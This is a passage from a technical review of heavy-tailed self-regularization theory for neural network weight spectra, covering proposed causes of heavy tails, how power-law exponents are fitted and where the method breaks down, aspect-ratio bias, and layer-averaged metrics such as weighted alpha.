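Martin and Mahoney use independent extreme entries only to imitate a matrix that is in fact strongly correlated, so they say that a heavy-tailed ESD does not imply heavy-tailed entries. Shuffling a matrix's entries is, in principle, an easy way to tell whether a tail comes from extreme entries or from correlations. It keeps the entries' sizes but destroys their arrangement, so a tail due to extreme entries would survive. When Martin and Mahoney shuffled the first fully connected layer of the small AlexNet, trained at batch size 16, the spikes disappeared and the Marchenko–Pastur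 curve fitted well.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) report in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that trained weight matrices generally have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed entries. Conjecture, an AI company, qualifies this in *basic facts about language models during training*. It found that the weights of language models start out Gaussian and mostly develop heavier tails during training, though a power law never fits them particularly well. The attention output matrices stayed close to Gaussian throughout.

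### Noise that multiplies the weights

The oldest of the proposed causes is the randomness of SGD. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, showed that it can produce power laws even from data with no extreme values. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx, trained on one noisy example at a time with squared error and learning rate γ. Each update is

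w ← (1 − γx²)w + γxy.

The first term multiplies w by a random factor, and the second adds noise. When γx² = 0.5, the first term halves w, but when γx² = 3, it overshoots and multiplies w by −2.

Suppose one example in five overshoots. The weight usually shrinks, but an occasional run of doublings makes it very large. In the long run, the chance that |w| exceeds t falls off roughly as t^(−2). The tail exponent is the positive number p for which the average of |1 − γx²|^p equals 1, and here p = 2 because (4/5)(1/2)² + (1/5)2² = 1. If one example in three overshoots, the exponent drops to 1 and the tail gets heavier. If each update instead averages the gradient over all the data, γx² is replaced by its average, which is 1 in the one-in-five case, so the multiplying factor is 0 and the tail disappears.

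Hodgkinson and Mahoney extended this to many other models and optimizers. The main conditions are that updates shrink distances on average but, with positive probability, expand them even far from the optimum. Smaller batches, larger learning rates, more varied data and stronger penalties on squared weights should all make the tail heavier. The first prediction agrees with the batch-size experiment.

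However, the theory concerns the sizes of the weights, not the eigenvalues of a matrix. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), who studied the same mechanism in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, connected the two by taking heavy-tailed spectra as a sign of heavy-tailed weights. That inference is doubtful because the entries of trained matrices are not heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and Mahoney left the proof for spectra to future work. In 2025, Hodgkinson and colleagues still considered the question open and added that the mechanism in its present form seems to arise mainly when training is chaotic.

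*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives equations for how the squared singular values of a weight matrix change under SGD. The values move randomly, repel one another, and settle into a distribution with a bulk and a power-law tail. The paper's predictions agreed with the spectra of transformers and fully connected networks in controlled experiments. This is closer to the explanation the theory requires, because the randomness acts directly on the eigenvalues and the argument does not rely on extreme entries in the matrix.

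Measurements of gradient noise conflict. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found heavy tails, while *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four tests to its own networks and found light tails in every case. The multiplicative theory is consistent with both results, because it does not require the noise in any one gradient to be heavy-tailed. How the noise changes with the gradient is more relevant to the theory. In small language models trained on web text, *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy-tailed noise whose average size grew in proportion to the gradient, as would be expected if the noise were multiplicative.

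### Large steps without noise

Noise from random batches cannot be the only cause, because heavy tails also appear without it. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) computed every gradient on the full training set. They used a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units and 2,000 random Gaussian inputs of 1,000 numbers each. The labels depended on a single direction in the input, plus some noise. They trained only the first layer, then fitted the second by ridge regression on separate data.

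One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 barely changed the first layer's ESD, but a rate of 2,000 produced a spike. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, a rate of 1 was enough. Adam's first step moves almost every weight up or down by the learning rate η. If the signs of these changes form a rank-one pattern, the change to the 1,500 × 1,000 weight matrix has a singular value of η√(1,500 × 1,000), or about 1,225η. A spike becomes visible in a matrix of this size when that singular value reaches 35, which requires a learning rate of about 0.03. This is consistent with the experiments, in which rates below 0.01 did not improve generalization after one step.

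The spike's direction tends to line up with the direction that determines the labels. Over further large steps, the spike and the bulk interact, and the ESD passes through bulk-decay to a heavy tail. A learning rate of 1 produced the tail in 10 steps, while a rate of 0.1 took up to 10,000. The number of updates may therefore partly explain the batch-size experiment, since the small-batch networks took many more steps.

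Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how long the tail takes to appear. In 330 runs of a similar setup, the number of Adam steps was roughly proportional to

d^0.772 / g^0.626,

where d is the input dimension and g is the distance between the spike and the bulk edge after the first step. Doubling g cuts the time by about a third, and doubling d lengthens it by about 70%. The formula accounts for 68% of the variation among runs that developed a tail.

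A large first spike is not enough to produce a heavy tail. Liu proved that if every gradient points in the same rank-one direction, Adam's updates can stay rank-one, so the spike grows without spreading into a tail. Plain gradient descent never produced a tail in Liu's runs, even when it produced a spike, but Kothapalli and colleagues obtained a tail with it at a learning rate of 2,000. The optimizer's role is unsettled because the two papers tested different learning rates and Liu used a stricter definition of a heavy tail, which required several measures of the spectrum to agree.

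Both papers also compared the tail with test error. Kothapalli and colleagues found that networks generalized well at suitable learning rates, where the fitted exponents were between 2 and 2.5. In Liu's runs, test error did not fall steadily as the tail got heavier, and the heaviest tails were not consistently the best, so a lower exponent does not always mean a better network even in this simple setting.

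### Structure from the data

The third proposed cause is the data. Large datasets often have covariance matrices with power-law spectra, and training could pass this structure on to the weights. There is good evidence that the tail contains information about the task. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained two-layer networks on labels that depended on a few directions in the input. In one case with five such directions, the trained spectrum had five leading outliers and a heavy-tailed bulk, and the eigenvectors of the 100 largest eigenvalues had turned towards the relevant directions. Networks with heavy-tailed spectra generalized better than those whose spectra had stayed the same or gained only one outlier.

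But the data need not have a power-law spectrum for the weights to acquire one, since the inputs of Kothapalli and colleagues were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Hodgkinson and colleagues raise a second objection. If the tail came from the data alone, different networks trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and they do not. Martin and Mahoney's measurements of ImageNet classifiers illustrate this. The output layers of three networks from the VGG family, which have the same shape, 1,000 × 4,096, have these exponents:

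| Network | α without batch normalization | α with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 2.83 | 2.99 |
| VGG16 | 2.09 | 3.03 |
| VGG19 | 2.07 | 3.03 |

Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, raises the exponent by almost 1 in the two deeper networks, even though the data are the same. Hodgkinson and colleagues conclude that the network's design must also contribute. They propose the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution as a model in which added structure makes the spectrum heavy-tailed without requiring heavy-tailed matrix entries.

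## Fitting the tail exponent, and whether the tail is a power law

The tail exponents that Martin and Mahoney report, such as the 2.29 for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, come from a method that Clauset and colleagues devised for data of any kind. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied it to hundreds of published networks with WeightWatcher, Martin's open-source tool for computing spectral measures from a model's weights. For one weight matrix W, the steps are:

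1. Compute the singular values of W and square them to get the eigenvalues.
2. Choose a trial cutoff x_min and keep only the n eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that are at least as large.
3. Estimate the exponent as α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/x_min).
4. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap, at any value of λ, between the share of tail eigenvalues below λ and the share that the fitted power law predicts.
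5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other cutoffs, and keep the cutoff with the smallest distance, together with its α.

*Powerlaw* (2013) introduced a Python package that automates the search by trying every distinct value in the data as a cutoff.

The formula in step 3 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of α, the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. In a power-law tail, the logarithms ln(λ/x_min) follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1), so the estimate is 1 plus the reciprocal of their sample mean.

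### A worked example

Take the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, with a cutoff of 1. Their logarithms add up to 4.459, so α = 1 + 5/4.459 ≈ 2.12. The table compares the fitted law with the data:

| Eigenvalue | Logarithm | Predicted share below it | Observed share below it | Observed share up to and including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
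| 2 | 0.693 | 0.540 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.708 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.903 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The largest gap is 0.185, just below 1.2. The fitted law places 18.5% of the tail below that value, but none of the observed tail lies there. Raising the cutoff to 1.2 changes α to 2.41 and increases the largest gap to 0.20, so the lower cutoff fits better.

Changing the 8 to a 4 shortens the tail and raises α to 2.33. Multiplying every eigenvalue and the cutoff by ten does not change α, because the formula contains only ratios, so α is a shape metric.

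The standard error of α for a fixed cutoff is about (α − 1)/√n. That is 0.5 for these five eigenvalues, but only about 0.05 for a tail of 500 with the same exponent. Choosing the cutoff adds uncertainty. Clauset and colleagues explain that a cutoff that is too low biases α, because the fit includes data that do not follow a power law, while one that is too high discards good data. *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014) measures this uncertainty by repeating the whole search on many samples drawn from the data with replacement.

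### Choices that change the exponent

Two people can follow this procedure on the same network and get different exponents, partly because they may treat the upper end of the fit differently. Martin and colleagues call their fits "truncated" because they assume a power law only up to the largest eigenvalue. If the fit treats that eigenvalue as a hard limit, the formula in step 3 no longer applies exactly, and the estimate is lower. For the five eigenvalues above, the estimate drops from 2.12 to about 1.42. In a tail of 500 eigenvalues from a true power law, the change would be only about 0.02.

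Convolutional layers can be converted to matrices in more than one way. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, slicing by filter position gives nine 128 × 64 matrices with 64 eigenvalues each. Stacking the slices gives one 1,152 × 64 matrix. A third method applies a Fourier transform to the filters first and produces many more singular values. Martin and colleagues consider the Fourier method mathematically sound but computationally demanding, and they chose slicing because it is the fastest and easiest to reproduce.

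Embedding layers, which turn words into lists of numbers, have an unusual scale. In OpenAI's first GPT model, the largest eigenvalue is between about 10 and 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer. The scale doesn't affect α, but it affects any measure that includes the largest eigenvalue, so Martin and colleagues left embedding layers out of their averages for the GPT models.

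Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, also leave out every layer with an α of 8 or more, since such a value indicates either a poor fit or a nearly random matrix. This cutoff can make a network's mean α jump. If four layers have α values of 3, 3, 3 and 7.9, the mean is 4.2. If the last value rises to 8.1, that layer is left out and the mean falls to 3, although the network has become slightly worse by the theory's standard.

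Martin and colleagues say that the method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 and is imprecise outside that range, especially above it. Steep tails are hard to measure because they are short. With 100 tail eigenvalues and α = 8, the largest is typically only 1.9 times the cutoff, and a tail that short looks much like the edge of a Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

Even with a moderate exponent, the tail covers a narrow range of eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney quote the physicist Didier Sornette's rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three powers of ten. With α = 3, a span of two powers of ten requires about 10,000 tail eigenvalues, but AlexNet's largest fully connected layer has only 4,096 eigenvalues in total.

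The search for a cutoff may also find no clear best value. For the last layer of VGG16, which Martin and Mahoney present as a nearly ideal case, the distance is smallest at a cutoff near the peak of the histogram. But in some less accurate networks, the upper tail is cut short and a wide range of cutoffs gives similarly poor fits. Martin and Mahoney call power-law fitting "very finicky" and recommend plotting the spectrum on several kinds of axes before trusting the fitted exponent.

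### How to read α

The usual interpretation of the exponent for a single layer is as follows:

| α | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Overtrained, with one or a few eigenvalues dominating |
| Near 2 | Correlations at many scales, and the best generalization |
| 2 to 4 | Well trained |
| 4 to 6 | Less well trained, though a smaller α is still better |
| Above 6 | Undertrained, or not a power law at all |

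*Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (Ye, 2023) gives the outer limits and associates values of α below 2 with the rank-collapse phase. For layers with α above 6, Martin and colleagues trust only that α is large, not its exact value. They add that the histograms of these layers usually have the bulk-decay or bulk-plus-spikes shape.

The lower limit is less clear in practice. In Martin and Mahoney's early measurements, three VGG networks with batch normalization each had a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with an α between 1.95 and 1.98. These are ordinary ImageNet classifiers with no reported rank collapse, so a value slightly under 2 is only weak evidence of overtraining.

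The theoretical case for a boundary at α = 2 also depends on how well Martin and Mahoney's random matrix model describes a trained matrix. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning that builds on HT-SR, calls 2 a critical value on the grounds that the eigenvalue distribution has infinite variance below it. For a density proportional to λ^(−α), however, the variance is already infinite at α = 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. *SETOL*'s claim is correct for the entries of Martin and Mahoney's model matrices, whose variance is infinite when α is below 2.

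### How much of the spectrum looks random

Three physicists at Leipzig tested both the bulk and the tail. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, started with the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a large random matrix, neighbouring values repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. After rescaling to an average gap of 1, the gaps s follow approximately the density

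(πs/2) · e^(−πs²/4).

They compared this formula with 22 trained matrices from small networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, and could not reject it at the 5% level for any of them.

Thamm and colleagues also examined the singular vectors, which give the directions that a matrix stretches. In a random matrix, the entries of each vector follow a bell curve. Most vectors in the trained matrices were also consistent with a bell curve, and the clearest exceptions were those with the largest singular values. They conclude that a few large singular values and their vectors hold most of what the network has learned.

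A layer can learn something even if its spectrum still looks random. In one experiment, a network was trained so that its weights barely moved. The spectrum of its second layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko–Pastur, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.2% for normal training. Resetting that layer to its starting weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something.

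Like HT-SR, the finding about singular vectors places the learned structure among the large eigenvalues. But it raises a problem for α when the best cutoff is near the peak of the histogram, as in VGG16's last layer, because the fitted tail then probably includes many eigenvalues whose directions look random. Those eigenvalues also affect α, since every eigenvalue above the cutoff counts equally in n.

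### Testing the power law

Thamm and colleagues then tested whether the tail follows a power law. They fitted a power law to each spectrum, generated 2,500 artificial data sets from the fit, and fitted each of those in turn. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that are at least as far from their own fitted law as the real eigenvalues are from theirs. A p-value below 0.05 means that data from a true power law would fit this badly less than 5% of the time.

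They also compared the power law with an exponentially truncated one, λ^(−α)e^(−βλ), which falls off faster at large eigenvalues. They rejected the plain power law if its p-value was below 0.05 or if the truncated form fitted significantly better. The results for eight layers were:

| Layer | α | p-value of power law | p-value of comparison with truncated form | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, second layer | 2.51 | 0.0019 | 0.000 | Rejected |
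| Small AlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.9628 | 0.363 | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | 0.359 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | 0.211 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third fully connected layer | 3.02 | 0.9990 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 2.27 | 0.0011 | 0.142 | Rejected |
| VGG19, second fully connected layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | 0.055 | Rejected |
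| VGG19, third fully connected layer | 2.07 | 0.0590 | 0.001 | Rejected |

The power law failed in six of the eight layers. The last layer of VGG19 narrowly passed the first test, but the truncated power law fitted that layer significantly better.

For the six layers of AlexNet and VGG19, these exponents match Martin and Mahoney's to two decimal places, so the disagreement is about how to interpret them. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with a truncated power law and with exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal distributions. In each of the ImageNet classifiers they examined, either the plain or the truncated power law fitted best. This is compatible with the rejections, because the best of five candidates can still fit badly.

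Whether the test rejects a power law also depends on the number of eigenvalues. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.05 is unremarkable with 100 eigenvalues, but with 2,000 it is strong evidence against a power law. In Martin and Mahoney's fits, the distances ranged from about 0.02 to 0.05, so the curves were close to the data even in some layers that failed the test. For example, AlexNet's first layer had a distance of 0.053 and a p-value of 0.0004.

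Thamm and colleagues therefore also computed the slope at each point of the cumulative distribution's tail, averaging over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues. A true power law would give a constant slope. In the last layer of VGG19, the local slope corresponded to an α of about 2 among the moderately large eigenvalues and about 3 among the very largest. The fitted value of 2.07 describes the middle of the spectrum but misses the faster fall at the top. This evidence is harder to dismiss as an effect of sample size because it shows a change of shape.

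### Replies to the rejections

One possible reply is that the test is faulty. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) reports that the procedure of Clauset and colleagues can reject a power law for simulated data that do have a power-law tail, because it chooses a cutoff well below the point where the tail starts. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) found the same problem in data that follow one power law at small values and another at large ones. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) adds that the method does not extend to power laws with an upper limit.

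Some of the eight tails may therefore be power laws after all. But that would not make the published exponents correct. If the cutoff is too low, α mostly measures the slope near the cutoff rather than the exponent of the tail.

Another reply is to adopt the truncated form, which Hodgkinson and colleagues say can provide more informative fits to weight spectra. It can never fit worse than the plain power law, which is the case β = 0. It also reproduces the steepening in VGG19. For example, on logarithmic axes the local slope of λ^(−2)e^(−0.1λ) is −2.1 at λ = 1 and −3 at λ = 10.

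The results above support this reply only in part. The truncated form fit significantly better in the small fully connected network and in the last layer of VGG19. In the other four layers that failed, the improvement could have been due to chance, and Thamm and colleagues did not test whether the truncated form fits acceptably.

The truncated form also has two parameters, α and β. If one layer has a low α and a high β and another has the opposite, it is unclear which has the heavier tail. Researchers have to choose one parameter as the measure, and Ye chose the truncation coefficient, β, because Yang and colleagues had found that it tracks translation quality best.

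Martin and Mahoney hold that the exact form of the tail matters little. They fit power laws "for simplicity" and treat α as a summary of the spectrum's shape. Thamm and colleagues similarly call the exponent a heuristic for comparing spectra. On this view, a low p-value does not rule out using α, because α can still summarize the shape of a tail that is not exactly a power law.

Treating α as only a summary removes much of the support for the universality classes and the critical value of 2, which assume a real power law. Thamm and colleagues make this point when they question whether trained matrices belong to a heavy-tailed random ensemble at all. The exponent fitted to a curved tail also depends on where the fit begins, so two layers with nearly the same spectrum can get different exponents if the search selects different cutoffs.

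A more recent test on transformers leaves open whether the tail is a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) fitted power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions to the query, key and value matrices of attention layers. For one value matrix from the start of the encoder, the power law fitted better than the exponential across all the datasets and designs tested. This is good evidence of a heavy tail, but the exponential is a weak alternative to test against. Clauset and colleagues warn that other distributions are hard to rule out in small samples even when the data follow a power law.

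### The effect of a matrix's proportions

The exponent α also depends on the shape of the matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a random matrix spread out most when it is square and bunch together as its aspect ratio grows. A narrower spectrum gives a larger α even when the matrices are untrained.

The size of the effect follows from the law itself. If the tail consists of the larger half of the eigenvalues, the formula for α gives these values for untrained matrices:

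| Matrix | Aspect ratio | α before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 128 × 64 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 512 × 100 | 5.12 | 3.8 |
| 1,152 × 64 | 18 | 6.2 |

The second and fourth rows are the sliced and stacked versions of the convolutional layer described earlier. Before training, the sliced version would have an exponent in the well-trained range, the stacked version would look undertrained, and the square matrix would look nearly ideal. The usual interpretation of α therefore cannot be applied to fits that use a fixed share of the eigenvalues, since it was developed using fits that search for a cutoff.

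Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, show that this bias affects real network designs. They use the Hill estimator, which applies the same formula to a fixed number of the largest eigenvalues. In freshly initialized ResNet34 and VGG19 networks, where all layers are equally untrained, the estimator gave some layers much larger exponents than others. Widening the networks also raised the output layer's exponent. In a trained 100-class classifier, the 512 × 100 output layer looked undertrained.

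Their correction, called FARMS, slides a window of fixed size over each matrix to cut it into submatrices, which may overlap and all have the same aspect ratio. It then pools the eigenvalues of the submatrices and fits the exponent to the pooled spectrum. For example, a 512 × 100 matrix yields at least five 100 × 100 submatrices, and so at least 500 eigenvalues. If the matrix is random and the tail is defined as the larger half of the eigenvalues, FARMS changes its α from 3.8 to 2.1, the same value as for any other random matrix. For convolutional layers, Hu and colleagues pool the eigenvalues across filter positions at each window location, fit an exponent for each location, and average the exponents. With FARMS, all the layers of an untrained network had nearly the same exponent, and widening the network no longer changed it.

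They also tested whether the corrected exponents are more useful in practice, for example in TempBalance, which gives larger learning rates to layers with larger exponents. TempBalance normally excludes layers with extreme shapes, and including them lowered VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, from 74.19% to 73.22%. With FARMS, including those layers left accuracy steady or improved it. Averaged over five settings, FARMS raised the accuracy of four networks by only 0.14 to 0.32 percentage points.

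The effect was larger in pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Hu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B, using the exponents to decide how much to cut from each layer. The correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 96.02 to 79.42. The theory does not determine the size or number of windows, and 79.42 was the best result from 16 combinations of the two. The median was about 84, and two combinations did worse than no correction.

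Cutting up a matrix can also hide weak signals. In the 4,000 × 1,000 noise matrix from the discussion of training phases, a learned direction becomes visible once its singular value exceeds about 45. If a direction with singular value 50 is spread evenly over the matrix, its singular value in each 1,000 × 1,000 window is only 25. This is below the window's threshold of about 32, so the direction can't be distinguished from the bulk. Under these assumptions, the correction would miss any single direction with a singular value between about 45 and 63 in the full matrix.

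The bias limits the claim that α does not depend on the size of a network. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change α, but adding weights may. A random matrix keeps the same Marchenko–Pastur curve when both its dimensions double, but not when only one does. Widening a classifier changes the curve for its output layer, because the number of classes stays fixed while the other dimension grows.

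Martin and Mahoney's measurements of the output layers of four DenseNets show a pattern that this bias would produce:

| Network | Output layer | Aspect ratio | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1,000 × 1,024 | 1.02 | 3.32 |
| DenseNet169 | 1,000 × 1,664 | 1.66 | 3.38 |
| DenseNet201 | 1,000 × 1,920 | 1.92 | 3.41 |
| DenseNet161 | 1,000 × 2,208 | 2.21 | 3.45 |

The exponents fall in the same order as the aspect ratios. The differences are small and could have other causes, but they can still determine how similar networks rank. Comparisons are more reliable when the networks differ only in depth or training settings and their layers have the same aspect ratios.

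## Combining layers into one score

A network has a tail exponent for every weight matrix, but ranking networks takes a single number for each. The simplest choice is mean alpha, the plain average of the exponents over a network's L matrices. Martin and Mahoney proposed weighted alpha in 2019. It multiplies each exponent by the base-10 logarithm of the same matrix's largest eigenvalue before averaging:

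α̂ = (1/L) Σ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ.

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented network with three layers:

| Layer | α | λ_max | log λ_max | α log λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 1.30 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 3.01 |
| Average | 3.33 | | 1.30 | 3.64 |

The network's mean alpha is 3.33 and its weighted alpha is 3.64. The third layer has the worst exponent and raises mean alpha the most, but it adds the least to weighted alpha because its largest eigenvalue is small. The weights in weighted alpha do not add up to one, so it is not a weighted average in the usual sense. Dividing it by the sum of the weights would give the usual weighted average, 2.80.

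Martin and colleagues added the log α-norm, which uses all the eigenvalues of each matrix:

(1/L) Σₗ log(Σᵢ λᵢ^αₗ).

In the earlier fitting example, the five eigenvalues were 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, and α was 2.12. Raised to the power α, the eigenvalues add up to about 100, of which the largest contributes 82. The log α-norm of this layer is 2.00, while α log λ_max is 1.91. The log α-norm is never lower than α log λ_max and is usually only slightly higher. In an ideal tail of 100 eigenvalues, the sum is about 1.6 times its largest term when α = 2 and about 3 times when α = 4. For OpenAI's GPT and GPT2 models, Martin and colleagues obtained weighted alphas between 7.01 and 9.74, and the log α-norm was only 0.25 to 0.34 higher.

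### Opposite readings of a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney introduced weighting by the largest eigenvalue to address an apparent contradiction between HT-SR and norm-based theory. A smaller α is better in HT-SR and a smaller norm is better in norm-based theory, but a heavier tail lowers α and usually raises the norm. The two theories therefore seem to rank the same matrices in opposite orders.

The size of the conflict follows from the power law. The largest of n eigenvalues above the cutoff x_min is typically about x_min · n^(1/(α−1)). For 100 tail eigenvalues this gives:

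| α | Typical λ_max when x_min = 1 | α log λ_max when x_min = 1 | α log λ_max when x_min = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.40 | 8.40 |

A heavier tail raises weighted alpha when the tail starts at 1, as it would raise a norm, but mostly lowers it when the tail starts at 10, as it would lower α. Because the direction of the effect depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues, the weighting does not settle whether the norm-based or the α-based tradition is right.

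Trained matrices do not always show the conflict. In random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, heavier tails go with larger norms. Martin and Mahoney confirmed this in simulations, and *Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2021) argues for it heuristically. But in the convolutional layers of a trained VGG11, Martin and Mahoney found that the Frobenius norm rose with α and levelled off near α = 3, so small exponents went with small norms.

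In 2021, Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 small image classifiers released for a contest on predicting generalization. They compared mean alpha, a shape metric, with the log spectral norm (the average of log λ_max), a scale metric. Within groups of networks of equal depth, the two metrics tended to move in opposite directions, but R² ranged from 0.11 to 0.80, so in some groups scale explained little of the variation in shape. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) classes weighted alpha and the log α-norm as "hybrid" metrics because they combine shape and scale information.

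### The power-law–norm relation

Martin and Mahoney chose log λ_max as the weight because they wanted their score to agree with the product of Frobenius norms. They proposed that each layer approximately satisfies

α log λ_max ≈ log ‖W‖F²,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N. Averaged over layers, the right-hand side is the logarithm of the squared norm product divided by the depth. If the relation holds, weighted alpha is approximately a norm-based measure, and a low value is good in both traditions.

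Their derivation uses the earlier model of a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries, for an N × N matrix with μ close to zero:

1. One eigenvalue dominates such a matrix. The squared Frobenius norm equals N times the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, so it is about Nλ_max.
2. Taking logarithms and dividing by log λ_max gives log ‖W‖F² / log λ_max ≈ 1 + log N / log λ_max.
3. The largest eigenvalue grows as N^(4/μ−1), so log N / log λ_max ≈ μ/(4 − μ).
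4. The tail exponent of these matrices is α = 1 + μ/2. The relation therefore holds if μ/(4 − μ) ≈ μ/2.

To justify the last approximation, Martin and Mahoney expand μ/(4 − μ) around μ = 1.15. This gives about μ/2 − 1/6, and they then drop the 1/6. The exact values are:

| μ | μ/(4 − μ) | μ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

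The expressions μ/2 and μ/(4 − μ) are equal at μ = 2. At μ = 1.15, the expansion point, μ/2 is more than 40% too high. Martin and Mahoney present the case as the limit of small μ, but there μ/(4 − μ) approaches μ/4, which is half of the μ/2 used in their argument.

Adding 1 to each side makes the mismatch look smaller. At μ = 0.5, the ratio of logarithms is 1.14 and α is 1.25, but both multiply log λ_max, which is very large. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, λ_max is about 10²¹ and ‖W‖F² is about 10²⁴. The base-10 logarithm of the squared norm is therefore about 24, while α log λ_max is 26.25, so the relation overestimates the squared norm by a factor of nearly 180.

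The first step also fails for μ between 2 and 4, where Martin and Mahoney place most trained networks, because no single eigenvalue dominates the sum. At μ = 3 and N = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue is about 10 and the sum of all the eigenvalues is about 1,000, again ignoring constants.

Martin and Mahoney rely on measurements for this range. In random matrices with dimensions from about 100 to 1,000, α log λ_max rose almost linearly with log ‖W‖F², but in larger ones the relation levelled off. In VGG11, the two quantities rose together until α log λ_max reached about 2.5, and then the curve flattened. Martin and Mahoney describe the derivation as having "a physics level of rigor" and say that the empirical results ultimately justify it. *SETOL* later used statistical mechanics to give a more formal account of weighted alpha.

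A more basic problem is that the relation depends on the scale of W. Multiplying W by c adds 2α log c to the left side but only 2 log c to the right. With α = 3 and c = 10, the left side rises by 6 and the right by 2. For any layer with α above 1, the relation can therefore be exact at only one overall scale. This dependence doesn't appear in the derivation because the derivation ignores the constant in front of N^(4/μ−1), which contains the typical size of the entries.

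### Depth and width

Averaging over layers keeps the score from growing simply because a network has more layers, as it does for the logarithm of a norm product. Published formulas differ in whether they average. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines weighted alpha as a sum, while Martin and Mahoney's 2021 paper contains both versions. The choice can change how networks rank only when they have different numbers of matrices.

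The average also runs over matrices, not layers, so in a network with one fully connected layer and one convolutional layer sliced into nine matrices, the convolutional layer supplies nine of the ten terms.

The effect of width is harder to remove. The exponent does not depend on the scale of the weights, but it does depend on the aspect ratio of the matrix. The largest eigenvalue depends on width unless the weights get smaller as the layer gets wider. For a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is about 4,000, and doubling both dimensions doubles it. If the variance is instead one over the width, as in the earlier random networks, the largest eigenvalue stays near 4. Standard initialization schemes shrink the weights of wider layers in roughly this way, which is why Martin and colleagues use most published weights unchanged.

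### Dependence on normalization

Multiplying a matrix by c multiplies its eigenvalues by c² and so adds 2α log c to its term in weighted alpha. Because this shift depends on α, rescaling the weights of two networks by the same factor can reverse their ranking. Suppose every layer of one network has α = 2 and λ_max = 100, and every layer of another has α = 4 and λ_max = 5. Their weighted alphas are 4.00 and 2.80, so the second looks better. Multiplying all the weights in both networks by √10 changes the scores to 6.00 and 6.80, so the first looks better.

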